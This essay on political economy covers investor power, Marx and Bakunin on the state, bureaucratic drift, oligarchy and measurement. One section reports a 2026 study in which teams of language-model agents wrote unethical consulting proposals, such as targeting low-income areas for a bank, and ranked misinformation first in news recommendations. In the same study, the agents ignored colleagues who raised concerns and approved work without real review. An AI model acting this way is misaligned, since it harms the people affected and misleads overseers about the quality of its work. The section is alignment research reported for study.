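In *Capital Taxation with Open Borders* (1995), Wallerstein and Przeworski found that even when owners can move their money abroad, governments could still collect substantial taxes on uninvested profits, as long as investors did not expect the rates to rise. Under such a tax at 50%, the state in effect pays half the cost of each investment and takes half the proceeds, so a project returning 10% at home remains as attractive as one returning 10% abroad.

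Actual governments do seem to respond to investors. *Politics and the Structural Dependence of the State in Democratic Capitalist Nations* (Swank, 1992) covers 16 rich democracies from 1965 to 1984. Governments tended to cut the tax burden on companies when business investment was low, and the cuts were larger during economic crises. This does not show that the cuts were necessary, because ministers may have believed the simple version of the theory and never tried the taxes that Przeworski and Wallerstein had in mind.

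### France changes course

Mitterrand became president of France in May 1981, and his Socialist Party won a parliamentary majority the next month. The new government raised the minimum wage by 10% and family allowances by 25%. It cut the working week from 40 to 39 hours without loss of pay, added a fifth week of paid holiday, lowered the retirement age to 60, and nationalised five large industrial groups and most of the private banks.

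Investors began to sell francs and French shares as soon as Mitterrand won, much as Block had described. Inflation in 1982 was about 12%, more than twice the West German rate, and the trade deficit passed 90 billion francs. The government devalued the franc in October 1981, June 1982 and March 1983, and froze wages and prices for several months in 1982. In March 1983 it turned to austerity, raising taxes, cutting spending and limiting French tourists to 2,000 francs' worth of foreign currency a year. Some advisers wanted to leave the European Monetary System, which tied the franc to the German mark, and let the currency fall further. Mitterrand hesitated and then decided to stay.

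Private owners explain only part of this. France was expanding its economy while its main trading partners were in recession, so French households bought more imports while foreigners bought few extra French goods. Even without private investors, France would still have had to pay for German cars and Saudi oil. The government lost control of its economic strategy, but it kept some of the reforms it had promised, including the 39-hour week, the fifth week of holiday and retirement at 60.

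Spain's Socialist prime minister Felipe González faced investors' power more directly. In the Phenomenal World interview, Przeworski recalled González saying that a run on the peseta in the mid-1980s cost his government as much in three days as its health budget for the year.

### How far the Nordic countries got

Sweden's Social Democrats led the government from 1932 to 1976 with only one short break. Taxes rose from about a third of national income in the mid-1960s to about half around 1990, and firms such as Volvo and Ericsson kept investing. Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden still collect more than 40% of national income in taxes, compared with an average of about 34% among the mostly rich countries of the OECD. On the Gini index of income inequality, where 0 means everyone has the same income and 1 means one person has it all, these four countries score roughly 0.26 to 0.29 and the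 United States about 0.39.

The Depression brought the Swedish Social Democrats to power, as Block's account would suggest, but they built most of the welfare state during the prosperous decades after the war, when he would expect investors to have regained their veto. Przeworski and Wallerstein's model fits better. Sweden taxed personal incomes heavily but let companies set aside some profits untaxed for later investment. Denmark, Norway and Sweden also have a 25% sales tax, so workers pay for a good part of what they receive.

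Dependence on investors still influenced what Nordic workers asked for. Przeworski points out that the Scandinavian unions were strong enough to push wages up sharply but restrained them to protect investment. He also notes that social democrats defended spending on health and housing much more often as a way to make people more productive than as a matter of justice. In *Social Democracy as a Historical Phenomenon*, he called social democracy the only force on the left with an extensive record of reforms in favour of workers. But in *From Revolution to Reformism*, an essay published by History News Network, he argued that it left ownership unchanged and so kept adding to the inequality it was trying to reduce.

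Swedish unions did try to change ownership. In 1976 their main federation adopted a plan by the economist Rudolf Meidner that would have made large firms issue new shares worth 20% of their profits each year to union-controlled funds. Business owners had put up with high taxes, but they fought this plan openly, and tens of thousands of people marched against it in Stockholm in 1983. Parliament passed a much weaker version that year, and a centre-right government abolished it in the early 1990s. The opposition was an organised political campaign rather than the silent veto that Block described.

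Elections also limit what a movement can do in office. Raphael de Kadt, reviewing Przeworski's *Capitalism and Social Democracy*, takes its main lesson to be that socialist parties restricted themselves in this way when they decided to compete for votes. They needed supporters outside the working class, so they talked less about class. But a party that gives up a goal because most voters do not share it is doing what democracy requires, even if its founders would have been disappointed. The Nordic record suggests that private investment limits how fast a government can move, and perhaps how far it can change ownership, much more than it limits how much the government can tax and spend.

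### Bakunin's question and Marx's answers

The anarchists' objection would hold even if no private investor remained. Marx partly accepted it after the Paris Commune, the city government that revolutionaries ran for about ten weeks in 1871 until the French army crushed it. In *The Civil War in France*, he concluded that the working class "cannot simply lay hold of the ready-made state machinery" and use it for its own ends. He praised the Commune because voters could recall their councillors, officials earned workmen's wages and an armed citizenry replaced the standing army. He still thought workers would need some kind of state until they had defeated the old owners.

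The Russian anarchist Mikhail Bakunin wanted no state. He admired *Capital* and had begun to translate it, but he and Marx were rivals in the International, a federation of workers' organisations from several countries. Marx's supporters expelled him in 1872. The next year Bakunin published *Statism and Anarchy*, and Marx copied long extracts from it into a notebook, with his own replies between them. The notes appeared in 1926 as *Conspectus of Bakunin's Statism and Anarchy*.

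Bakunin asked whom the workers would rule if they became the ruling class. Forty million Germans could not all sit in the government, he argued, so a few people would govern in everyone's name. Even former workers would "cease to be workers" once they governed, and would begin to look down on those who still were. Elections would only hide this by making the will of a minority look like the will of the people. Bakunin expected the new rulers to be a small aristocracy of the educated and the peasants to fare worst. He did not believe that such a state would be temporary, and he saw a contradiction in calling it a people's state while holding that the people's freedom required its abolition.

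Marx replied that a worker who joins the government remains a worker, just as a factory owner who joins the town council remains a capitalist. This comparison supports Bakunin more than Marx. The factory owner keeps his factory while he sits on the council, but a weaver who becomes a full-time official leaves the loom for a salary and has a good reason not to go back. Marx was more convincing when he pointed to trade unions, whose members cannot all sit on the executive committee, and to the managers of workers' cooperatives, because these examples show that people can delegate a task without creating a master.

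His main answer was that political domination rests on class. Once the workers had abolished private ownership of production, handing out administrative jobs would become a "business matter" that gave nobody power over others. This assumes that control of the economy is not itself a source of privilege. Bakunin had already attacked that assumption in writings published in English as *Marxism, Freedom and the State*. He argued that a state that owned everything would be the only capitalist, banker and organiser of labour. Workers who quarrelled with it would have no other employer to go to.

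Engels defended authority more directly in "On Authority", a short article he wrote in 1872. He defined authority as imposing one person's will on another, and argued that modern industry could not do without it. In a cotton mill, everyone has to start when the steam engine starts. On a ship in danger, everyone's life depends on instant obedience to one person. He added that a revolution is itself highly authoritarian, since one part of the population forces its will on the rest with rifles and cannon.

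Much of this concerns coordination, which most anarchists accepted. In his introduction to the 1950 edition of *Marxism, Freedom, and the State*, Bakunin's translator K. J. Kenafick explains that Bakunin used "authority" to mean the right to command and enforce obedience, and that he approved of organisation and self-discipline. A crew can obey its captain in a storm and still choose another captain in port. The mill hands could likewise vote on when the engine starts. Engels allowed for such votes, but replied that the minority would still have to accept the result. His remark about revolution is harder to answer, because people who use force against an army usually end up forming one themselves.

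### Means that train the people who use them

The anarchists also had a more general reason to reject the state, which historians call the unity of means and ends. Bakunin's friend James Guillaume thought a free and equal society could not come out of an authoritarian organisation. The Italian anarchist Errico Malatesta compared a movement that uses the wrong means to a traveller who takes a wrong turning and ends up where the road leads instead of where he meant to go.

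In *Means and Ends* (2023), the historian Zoe Baker reconstructs the theory behind such remarks. According to this theory, people's abilities, desires and beliefs develop through what they do. Workers who run their own union through open meetings learn to argue, compromise and expect a say. If they instead spend those years carrying out a central committee's orders, they learn to wait for orders, and the committee's members learn to enjoy giving them. A society without rulers needs people with the habits learned in open meetings, so a movement has to practise those habits before the revolution. On this view, even sincere revolutionaries who take over a state will fail, because governing will change what they want. The sociologist Robert Michels made a similar argument about socialist parties in 1911.

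It is hard to deny that methods affect results, but the anarchists needed the much stronger claim that a state can never help. The Factory Acts are a counterexample, since inspectors and fines gave mill workers free evenings when they could hold meetings. Bakunin himself thought even a very imperfect republic was far better than a monarchy, partly because it gradually trained people in public life. His own methods did not always match his aims. He set up secret societies, and in 1870 he wrote to a follower about the need for an "invisible" dictatorship of revolutionaries.

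### The Soviet Union, 1917 to 1930

The Bolsheviks took power in Russia in November 1917 in the name of the soviets, the councils that workers and soldiers had elected. In *The State and Revolution*, written a few months earlier, Lenin had promised the safeguards that Marx admired in the Commune, including that officials could be recalled and would earn workmen's wages. In the spring of 1918, rival socialists won elections to many city soviets. The Bolsheviks dissolved some of them, and in June they expelled most of their socialist rivals from the soviets' national executive.

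The same happened in the factories. Workers' committees had taken control of many of them in 1917, but by the end of 1920 single managers ran most of the large ones. In March 1921 the Communist Party, as the Bolsheviks now called themselves, condemned a group of members who wanted the unions to run industry, and banned organised factions. That month, the Red Army crushed the sailors of the Kronstadt naval base, who had demanded free elections to the soviets. Two months later, the communists in the metalworkers' union voted down the party's proposed leaders, but the party installed its own choices anyway. By 1929 Stalin had also removed Mikhail Tomsky, the national leader of the unions, who opposed his plans for very rapid industrialisation.

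Christian Rakovsky, a former head of the Soviet government in Ukraine, tried to explain this in a letter of August 1928, after Stalin had exiled him for opposition. He called the problem the "professional dangers" of power. When a class takes power, he argued, some of its members become administrators. At first they only do a different job, but the job brings better housing, cars and influence, and in time they form a separate social group. He concluded that many Soviet officials had changed so much, in outlook as well as in living standards, that they no longer belonged to the working class. Although Rakovsky was a Marxist who had governed, his account is very close to Bakunin's prediction of 1873. He still hoped that the party could be reformed, and he also blamed the workers for becoming passive.

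The workers had reason to be exhausted. Between 1917 and 1921 the industrial workforce shrank by more than half, and Petrograd lost about two-thirds of its inhabitants to war, hunger and flight. Many Marxists therefore blame the civil war rather than the form of the state. The war clearly mattered, but the Bolsheviks had begun to dissolve unfriendly soviets before the fighting became general in the summer of 1918, and they banned factions when they had nearly won the war.

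A better defence of Marx is that Russia did not meet his conditions. In his notes on Bakunin, he wrote that a social revolution was possible only where industrial workers were an important part of the population. About four in five Russians were peasants. He also warned that a workers' government must improve the peasant's life at once and must not "hit the peasant over the head", for example by abolishing his property. Stalin's government began forcing peasants onto collective farms in 1929, and millions died in the famine that followed. Marx was right about the danger, but he did not say in his notes who could stop a government that ignored his warning.

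Tony Cliff, a Marxist who worked in Britain, offered a rival explanation in a study first circulated in 1948 and later published as *State Capitalism in Russia*. Inside the Soviet Union, the state ran its factories like the workshops of a single firm, so they did not have to compete for customers. But the state had to keep up with the armies of richer countries. That took steel and machine tools, and to pay for them officials held down what workers could consume. Cliff argued that this put Soviet officials in the position of Marx's capitalists, who must accumulate capital or fail. He dated the start of this pattern to the first five-year plan, which began in 1928. Stalin described much the same pressure in 1931, when he warned that the country was fifty or a hundred years behind and had ten years to catch up before others crushed it. Heavy industry grew from well under half of industrial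 output in 1928 to more than half in 1932, while real wages fell steeply.

Bakunin had also anticipated part of this when he wrote that any state must seek complete power or see its neighbours devour it. But military competition cannot explain why the soviets and unions had lost most of their power by 1921, seven years before Cliff's turning point. It better explains what the rulers did once nobody could refuse them. Other Soviet leaders also wanted a strong army but favoured slower growth that left peasants and workers with more to live on. By 1929 there were no independent unions left that could have fought for that policy.

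Sweden fits Bakunin's argument poorly. Per Albin Hansson, the Social Democrat who led its government for most of the years from 1932 to 1946, had left school after four years and worked as an errand boy. He and his colleagues no doubt ceased to be workers in Bakunin's sense. But other parties, a free press and unions outside the state's control survived the Social Democrats' long rule, and when the party lost the election of 1976, it left office. Liberals would say that this is all one can ask of a state, and that rulers need not remain like the people they govern as long as those people can replace them.

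### The anarchists who joined a government

In July 1936, the CNT, a Spanish anarchist union confederation with more than half a million members, helped defeat an army rising in Barcelona. Workers took over most of the city's factories and its trams, and union militias held the streets. The CNT could probably have followed anarchist advice and abolished the regional government of Catalonia. Its leaders feared that this would amount to an anarchist dictatorship, so they left the government in place and shared power with other parties through a committee of militias.

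In September the CNT joined the Catalan government, which dissolved the committee. In November four CNT members became ministers in the national government, including Juan García Oliver at justice and Federica Montseny at health. They wanted weapons for the militias and a say in the war against General Franco's army. Over the following months, the government turned the militias into regular army units and extended its control over the factories that workers had seized.

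In May 1937 police tried to take Barcelona's telephone exchange from the CNT. Several hundred people died in the street fighting that followed, while García Oliver and Montseny broadcast appeals to CNT members to put down their guns. Later that month a new national government took office without the CNT. In August the government dissolved the anarchist-led council that governed eastern Aragon, and its troops broke up many of the region's collective farms.

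The CNT's ministers lost power to people who understood the state better and controlled more of its police. Their presence in the cabinet may have made this easier, because it discouraged the CNT's own members from resisting. Many anarchists concluded that the CNT had failed because it abandoned its principles, but the evidence supports only part of their theory. The ministers did not turn into a new ruling class, and six months in office is a short time for governing to change what people want.

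The CNT also had few good alternatives. Britain and France refused to sell arms to the Republic. From October 1936 most of its heavy weapons came from the Soviet Union, which dealt with the central government and did not want to arm anarchists. The Republic depended on its arms supplier much as Block's governments depend on investors. If the CNT had stayed out of office, it would have kept its principles and committees, but its militias on the Aragon front were already short of rifles and ammunition.

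## How organisations drift from the aims they were given

Even a government that keeps its investors content has to act through other people. A minister cannot inspect every mine or teach every class herself, so she relies on officials who know more about the work than she does and may want different things. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, in which the minister is the principal and the officials are her agents.

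A driver who takes a rattling car to a garage has the same problem. The mechanic can see whether the car needs a £20 bracket or a £600 exhaust, but the driver can't, and the mechanic earns more by fitting the exhaust. The driver is at risk only because the mechanic both knows more and gains from a bigger bill. The driver can insist on a fixed price in advance, which removes the temptation to fit an unnecessary exhaust but gives the mechanic a reason to rush the job.

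### Officials who know more than their masters

The German sociologist Max Weber described the political version of this problem in *Economy and Society*, which appeared after his death in 1920. He thought modern states could not do without trained officials, because no other form of administration was as fast, precise and consistent. But a ruler who depends on them, whether a king, a president or a parliament, is an amateur among experts. Officials have the training and the files, and they protect this advantage by keeping their knowledge secret. Weber thought a bureaucracy naturally prefers a poorly informed parliament. In 1918 he urged Germany to give its parliament the right to hold inquiries, in which members could question experts under oath with the responsible officials present.

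Weber also observed that an army occupying a country can usually keep the local administration running after replacing only its top officials. Officials who work for a foreign conqueror are hardly pursuing a programme of their own. Their knowledge enables them to resist a master, but whether they do depends on what they want.

### A bureau that asks for too much

Niskanen (1968), in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, proposed that officials want bigger budgets. He argued that an official's salary, power, reputation and patronage all grow with the budget, and that even public-spirited officials need money to make the changes they believe in. He also pointed out that a bureau offers its sponsor, usually a legislature, a whole programme for a whole budget, rather than selling its services one at a time as a shop does.

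Suppose a parliament pays for coastguard stations. The benefit of Q stations, in millions of pounds a year, is 10Q − Q², so each new station adds less than the one before. Each station costs £6 million a year to run.

| Stations | Benefit (£m) | Cost (£m) | Gain (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| 3 | 21 | 18 | 3 |
| 4 | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| 5 | 25 | 30 | −5 |

Parliament does best with two stations. Another station is worth having only while the benefit it adds, 10 − 2Q, exceeds its cost of 6, and the two are equal when Q is 2. The coastguard's chief knows these figures and offers four stations for £24 million or none at all. Parliament loses nothing by accepting, since the benefit is also £24 million, but the whole gain has gone. In general the chief asks for the largest programme whose benefit still covers its cost:

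10Q − Q² = 6Q, so Q = 4.

This coastguard runs every station as cheaply as possible, so an auditor would find no waste, but the third and fourth stations together cost £12 million and bring benefits of only £8 million. If each station cost £2 million instead, the chief would stop at five, since a sixth would add no benefit, and would ask for £25 million to run them when they cost only £10 million. Niskanen thought that the heads of such bureaus had no reason even to find out their lowest possible costs.

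The result depends heavily on the take-it-or-leave-it offer. Conybeare (1984), in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition*, pointed out that the result holds only if the bureau can charge its sponsor the most the sponsor would pay for each unit. In *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, Miller and Moe (1983) showed that a bureau that wants a bigger budget need not produce too much once the legislature can bargain. Suppose parliament makes the coastguard quote a price per station and then decides how many to buy. A second station adds £7 million in benefit, so parliament buys it only if the price is below that. A chief who wants the largest budget does best by quoting just under £7 million and selling two stations for almost £14 million. The stations cost only £12 million, but parliament buys none it would be better off without and keeps about half of the £4 million gain.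 Claar (1998), in *An Incentive-Compatibility Approach to the Problem of Monitoring a Bureau*, devised a scheme for sponsors who can demand such a quotation, borrowing from methods for regulating monopolists whose costs nobody else knows.

Niskanen's account of what officials want is also doubtful. In *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, the economist David Friedman compares an official who has $10 million but must spend $9.9 million of it on paper for tax forms with one who has $1 million and no duties. Most people would rather be the second official, so Friedman thinks officials want the money left over after they have done what they promised. A coastguard chief who wanted this would offer parliament two stations for £16 million, spend £12 million on them and keep £4 million for pleasant offices and extra staff. Parliament would get the right number of stations but none of the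 gain. Niskanen later accepted that officials care mainly about this spare money.

The political scientists André Blais and Stéphane Dion collected tests of the theory that officials try to maximise their budgets in *The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat* (1991). Officials usually asked for more money, but politicians often cut their requests, and there was little sign that officials in fast-growing bureaus earned much more or rose much faster. In *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice*, published the same year, Patrick Dunleavy offered a reason why officials might not benefit from bigger budgets. Most of a pensions department's budget goes straight to pensioners, so its senior staff gain little when the budget grows. Dunleavy thought they would rather work in a small, prestigious office close to ministers and leave routine work to others. After 1988 the heads of the British civil service went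 along with a reform that moved most of their staff into separate agencies, although officials trying to maximise their budgets would have been expected to fight it.

### How politicians keep control of agencies

If officials could usually impose their own plans, an agency's work would change little when the politicians overseeing it changed. The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, became much more ambitious in the 1970s and in 1978 proposed limits on television advertising to children. Congress then restricted its powers and briefly let its funding lapse. Many observers concluded that Congress was punishing an agency that had escaped its control.

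Barry Weingast and Mark Moran disputed this in a 1983 article. They argued that the commission had been doing what the senators on its oversight subcommittee wanted, until several of the commission's main supporters left the subcommittee and members who disliked regulation replaced them. They also found that the kinds of cases the commission took up had followed the subcommittee members' voting records. On their account, Congress rarely needed to hold hearings because the commission already knew what would please it. That may well be true, but an agency that nobody watches would also face few hearings, so how agencies behave when their overseers change is stronger evidence.

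Dan Wood and Richard Waterman provided such evidence in 1991. They tracked the output of seven US agencies, including those responsible for nuclear safety, food and drugs, and road safety, through the end of Jimmy Carter's presidency and the start of Ronald Reagan's. All seven responded to political pressure. New appointments at the top had the largest effects, ahead of changes to budgets or laws, which fits Weber's remark about occupying armies. But the agencies did not always obey. Wood had found in 1988 that the Environmental Protection Agency's enforcement of clean-air rules at one point moved in the opposite direction from what Reagan's appointees wanted. He concluded that elected politicians have limited influence over an agency with ample resources and staff who believe in its mission.

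Politicians can control an agency without watching it constantly. In 1984 Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished "police patrols", in which legislators inspect a sample of an agency's decisions, from "fire alarms", in which they enable citizens to see those decisions, complain and sue. Fire alarms take up much less of legislators' time, and they draw on people who already know about the problems, like the mill owners who complained about rivals breaking the Factory Act.

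Some people are much better placed than others to raise the alarm. A chemical company notices at once when an agency delays its permit, while a family living downwind may not know that the permit exists. An agency that responds only to alarms will therefore tend to drift towards the interests of whoever has the best lawyers, even if its officials don't intend this.

### Who wants to work for the state

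A principal has less need to watch agents who share its aims. Politicians can choose an agency head who shares theirs, but they know little about the thousands of people below, so whether those people share the aims depends largely on who applies.

Hanna and Wang (2014), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, asked 669 final-year students in Bangalore to roll a die 42 times in private and report the results, paying them half a rupee per point. Honest reports would average 147 points, but the median student reported 164, and 34% reported totals that an honest person would reach only about once in a hundred attempts. No single student's cheating could be proved. Students who cheated on the task were 6.3% more likely to want a government job, and those who kept more money for themselves instead of giving it to charity were also more interested in government work.

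Hanna and Wang then checked whether dice scores predicted behaviour outside the experiment. They gave the task to 165 government nurses, who played for sweets because the government did not allow cash. Researchers had already made surprise visits to the nurses' health centres over about two years, so they knew who had been absent on days for which they claimed pay. Nurses with dice scores above the median were 7.1% more likely to be fraudulently absent.

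Denmark, which regularly ranks among the world's least corrupt countries, shows the opposite pattern. In *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2015) tested 862 students of law, economics and political science in Copenhagen. People with these degrees hold most of the administrative jobs in the Danish state. Forty times, each student silently guessed a die roll, saw the result on a screen and only then reported the guess. Each reported guess that matched the roll earned 2 kroner (about 33 US cents).

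An honest student guesses right one time in six. A student who cheats on a share θ of the rolls reports a correct guess with probability 1/6 + 5θ/6, so researchers can estimate θ from the share s of correct guesses:

θ = (6/5)(s − 1/6).

A student who reports 20 correct guesses out of 40, for example, has an estimated cheating rate of 40%. Students who ranked public administration among their top two of eight career choices cheated 36% of the time on average, compared with 46% for the other students.

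Money seems to be part of the explanation. Danish students who cared most about pay cheated more and preferred the private sector, where graduates earn more. When Barfort and colleagues asked the students to choose between jobs at various hypothetical salaries, higher public pay attracted more of the dishonest ones. This counts against the common advice to prevent corruption by paying officials well, although a good salary also gives serving officials more to lose.

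Both experiments measured which jobs students wanted, and the state may not hire everyone who applies. A comparison of two countries also cannot prove that corruption itself explains the difference. It is plausible, though, that a corrupt service attracts people who hope to profit from it while an honest one puts them off. In that case a reformer who punishes corruption today may also get better applicants later.

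### Parties and unions that belong to their leaders

In a party or a union the principals are the members, and each of them has little reason to spend evenings checking on the leaders. Robert Michels, who had belonged to the German Social Democratic Party, argued in *Political Parties* (1911) that any large organisation would therefore end up under the control of a few people. He called this the iron law of oligarchy. His argument runs roughly as follows:

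1. A party with hundreds of thousands of members cannot meet to settle its daily business, so it leaves that business to a few people.
2. The work requires knowledge of law, finance and public speaking. The party pays full-time officials, who become better at it than anyone else.
3. These officials control the party's money, newspapers and agenda. Most members stay away from meetings and are grateful that someone else does the work, so the leaders become hard to replace.
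4. The leaders come to depend on the party for their income and status. A former metalworker who now edits a newspaper does not want to go back to the workshop.
5. They therefore avoid anything that might endanger the organisation, including the revolution it was meant to bring about.

Bakunin had predicted something similar for a workers' government, but Michels found it in a party that had never governed. In August 1914, after years of opposing militarism, the party's deputies voted to fund Germany's war. Some of them feared that the government would otherwise ban the party, which fits Michels's last step well. But many ordinary members supported the war too, so the vote is weaker evidence that the leaders had betrayed them.

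*Union Democracy* (1956), by Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman, describes an exception. The International Typographical Union, which represented printers in North America, had two lasting parties that competed for its offices, and its members regularly voted their leaders out. Many printers worked at night and spent their free time with other printers, in clubs and sports teams that the union's leaders did not run. There they could hear criticism of the leaders and learn how to organise a campaign, which weakened the third step in Michels's argument. Printers were also well paid. An officer who lost an election could return to his trade without losing much income or standing, so the fourth step was weaker too.

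The typographers' union is an exception to Michels's iron law of oligarchy, but the reasons it stayed democratic largely support his account of how oligarchy develops. Lipset and his colleagues chose to study the union because it was so unusual, and they doubted that many others could match its conditions.

*Laboratories of Oligarchy* (Shaw and Hill, 2014) tested the law on a much larger number of organisations. It studied wikis, websites that volunteers write together, on the commercial host Wikia. Many covered video games or television series. From more than 76,000 wikis, Shaw and Hill took the 1% with the most contributors and removed those with faulty data, leaving 683. The median wiki had 218 contributors and seven administrators, who can delete pages and block users. Wikis should be a hard test of Michels's law, since they can appoint any number of administrators and adding one uses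 no resources.

Shaw and Hill used weekly records from 2004 to 2010 to test three predictions. If a few people keep control as a wiki grows, it should become less likely to appoint new administrators, and the existing administrators should do more of the editing of rules and policy pages. If the administrators' aims also diverge from those of other members, the administrators should undo more of the work of experienced contributors. Counting only experienced contributors kept most spam and vandalism out of this last measure.

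All three predictions held, but the last two effects were tiny. When the number of contributors tripled, other things being equal, the odds of appointing a new administrator in a given week fell by about a fifth. Administrators' edits to policy pages rose by about 3%, and their reversals of experienced contributors' work by about 5%. Shaw and Hill attribute increases of this size to 1% growth in contributors, but their coefficients imply that it takes far more growth. They acknowledge that the changes amount to fractions of an edit per week, which members might not experience as a shift to oligarchy.

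The wikis are therefore good evidence that early leaders keep their positions, but much weaker evidence that those leaders turn an organisation away from its members' aims. An administrator who reverses an experienced contributor's edit may be correcting a mistake. Konieczny (2009), in *Governance, Organization, and Democracy on the Internet*, traced how Wikipedia's policy on verifying facts developed and found many factors that prevented or slowed oligarchy there. The study covered a single policy on an exceptionally large site, but Shaw and Hill also found some wikis much more democratic than the rest.

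### Teams of AI agents

Niskanen and Michels both attribute drift to the interests of officials. An organisation may also drift when everyone in it starts with the same values, because each person sees only a small part of the task. This is hard to test on people, whose values always differ, but researchers can build a whole team from copies of one language model.

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this with several models in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and their main experiment used Claude Opus 4.1, from 2025. Each agent was a copy of the model with a particular role, such as research director, cost analyst or web-search intern. The researchers gave the same 12 tasks to teams of agents and to single agents. In every task, a business goal conflicted with ethical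 behaviour.

In ten of the tasks, the agents worked as a consultancy and wrote a proposal for a client. The researchers based these on real cases in which US agencies took action against companies or individuals. In one, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25% and mentions that its most profitable customers are often poor or from minority communities. AI graders scored each proposal for business value and ethics, using principles Anthropic had published for Claude. In the other two tasks, the agents wrote software. One task was to recommend news articles that attract many views, and the other was to decide, on a limited budget, which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

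On average across the runs, the teams scored higher than single agents for business and lower for ethics. In the consultancy tasks, single agents led by 2.92 points on the 1-to-7 ethics scale. They refused to help more often, and a refusal earned a top ethics score, but the gap was still 2.27 points without the refusals. People also rated 74 of the proposals without knowing who had written them. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the teams' proposals an average of 0.38 for ethics and the single agents' 0.72.

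The records of the agents' work suggest that dividing the task was one cause. Agents with broad roles often raised ethical concerns, while those with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did their part without considering them. In one attempt at the news task, one agent on a team wrote documentation promising to minimise misinformation, while another wrote ranking code that put the articles most likely to contain misinformation first. Misinformation made up 88% of the team's top 50 articles, compared with 20% for a single agent that had written both the plan and the code. The team's selection had 4.1 million views and the single agent's had 2.7 million. The instructions set a target of less than 5% misinformation, which the single agent also missed.

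Agents who did notice a problem often failed to stop it. In the consultancies, other agents ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. One team's plan for the bank targeted postal areas with household incomes below $45,000. The team responded to the ethical objections by adding paperwork that the bank could use to defend itself against regulators. In the software teams, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve a colleague's work without checking whether it fitted their own. Changing the team's structure made little difference across 90 randomly chosen consultancies.

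Part of the contrast comes from the study's design, because the business graders marked proposals down for switching to a more ethical problem than the one the client had set. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only two kinds of work, that real projects involve many more documents, and that enforcement cases are an imperfect guide to what is wrong. Their ethics score measures only how closely the agents followed a developer's published standard. The human raters were ordinary online workers, not ethicists, and only one person rated each proposal.

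The gap in ethics scores between teams and single agents also depends on the model. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored poorly both alone and in a team, and GPT-5-mini often could not format its emails well enough to work in a team. With Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model than Opus 4.1, the gap nearly disappeared in two of the three settings. The table shows how far teams scored below single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

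| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |

In the news task, Opus 4.5 behaved better than Opus 4.1 both alone and in teams, but its teams still behaved worse than its single agents, by as wide a margin as Opus 4.1's did. A developer who tested only single agents would have predicted fairly well how teams would treat sepsis patients, but would have underestimated how much misinformation they would recommend.

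## What is lost when a system is run by prices, forms and targets

An official who wants what the minister wants can still steer badly, because neither of them sees much of what they govern. A health ministry cannot follow every patient, so it follows waiting times, death rates and budgets. Shops act on sales figures, and their customers act on prices. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, has argued that bureaucracies, markets and AI all depend on such narrow inputs. No large system could work without them, since nobody has time to read a million medical records. But people who act on a few figures tend to reshape the world to fit those figures, and they may find out too late that something they ignored was important.

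### Forests that officials could count

The political scientist James C. Scott illustrated this with German forestry in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). In the late eighteenth century, states such as Prussia and Saxony drew part of their income from timber and feared that it would run out, so they wanted to know how much they had. The forester Johann Gottlieb Beckmann sent assistants through a plot of woodland with a counted supply of nails in five colours, one for each size of tree, and they hammered a matching nail into every trunk. He subtracted the leftover nails from the original supply to get the number of trees of each size. Foresters could then use the typical volume of wood in each size of tree to estimate the yield of a whole forest.

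The inventory covered wood that the state could sell. It left out the acorns, medicinal plants and grazing that villagers used, and the insects, fungi and rotting logs that kept the soil fertile. Over the following decades, foresters changed the woods to suit the inventory. They cleared the undergrowth and planted spruce or pine trees of the same age in straight rows, which made them easy to count, fell and sell.

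The first spruces grew very well, but the second generation grew much worse. Scott cites an estimate that production fell by 20% to 30%. He explains that the first trees had lived off soil the old mixed forest had built up, and that the plantations did not replenish it. Storms and pests also did more damage among identical trees. Foresters eventually hung nesting boxes for birds and brought in ant colonies to replace the wildlife they had cleared away.

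A spruce takes about eighty years to mature, so the foresters who planted the first rows died before they could see the later ones grow poorly and learn from it. The villagers' losses began at once, but the inventory did not record them.

Scott calls a society legible when officials can understand it from a distance. For example, states gave people permanent surnames so that tax collectors could tell them apart. Scott did not think legibility was always harmful. A government cannot vaccinate children if it does not know where they live. He thought the great disasters, such as the forced collectivisation of Soviet farming, also required planners with extreme faith in their own science, a state willing to use force and a population too weak to resist.

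Scott's argument resembles the free-market case against planning, although he took care to distance himself from it. Markets simplify too. Farrell and Fourcade point out in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (2023) that traders turned grain, timber and meat into standard grades that they could sell in bulk, and that grain buyers drew up categories that favoured themselves over farmers.

### Paying people for what can be measured

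People often change their behaviour when they know someone is measuring it. The economist Charles Goodhart, who advised the Bank of England, noticed this in monetary policy. The amount of money in the economy had moved roughly in step with spending, so governments tried to control inflation by controlling the money supply. Banks and borrowers then changed how they did business, and the relationship broke down. In its popular form, Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

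Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed that paying people according to a measure can lead them to neglect work it leaves out, even when the measure is accurate. One of their examples was a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests did not cover.

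Suppose a teacher has ten units of effort each week. She puts m units into skills the tests cover and u into skills they do not, and the value of her work to her pupils is √(m × u).

| Effort on tested skills | Effort on untested skills | Value to pupils |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 4 | 4.9 |
| 7 | 3 | 4.6 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

When the teacher moves the first unit of effort to tested skills, her effort on them rises by a fifth and her pupils lose only 2% of the value. Moving the last unit removes all the remaining value. A school that tried a weak incentive might therefore see scores rise with little apparent harm and wrongly conclude that a strong one would work even better.

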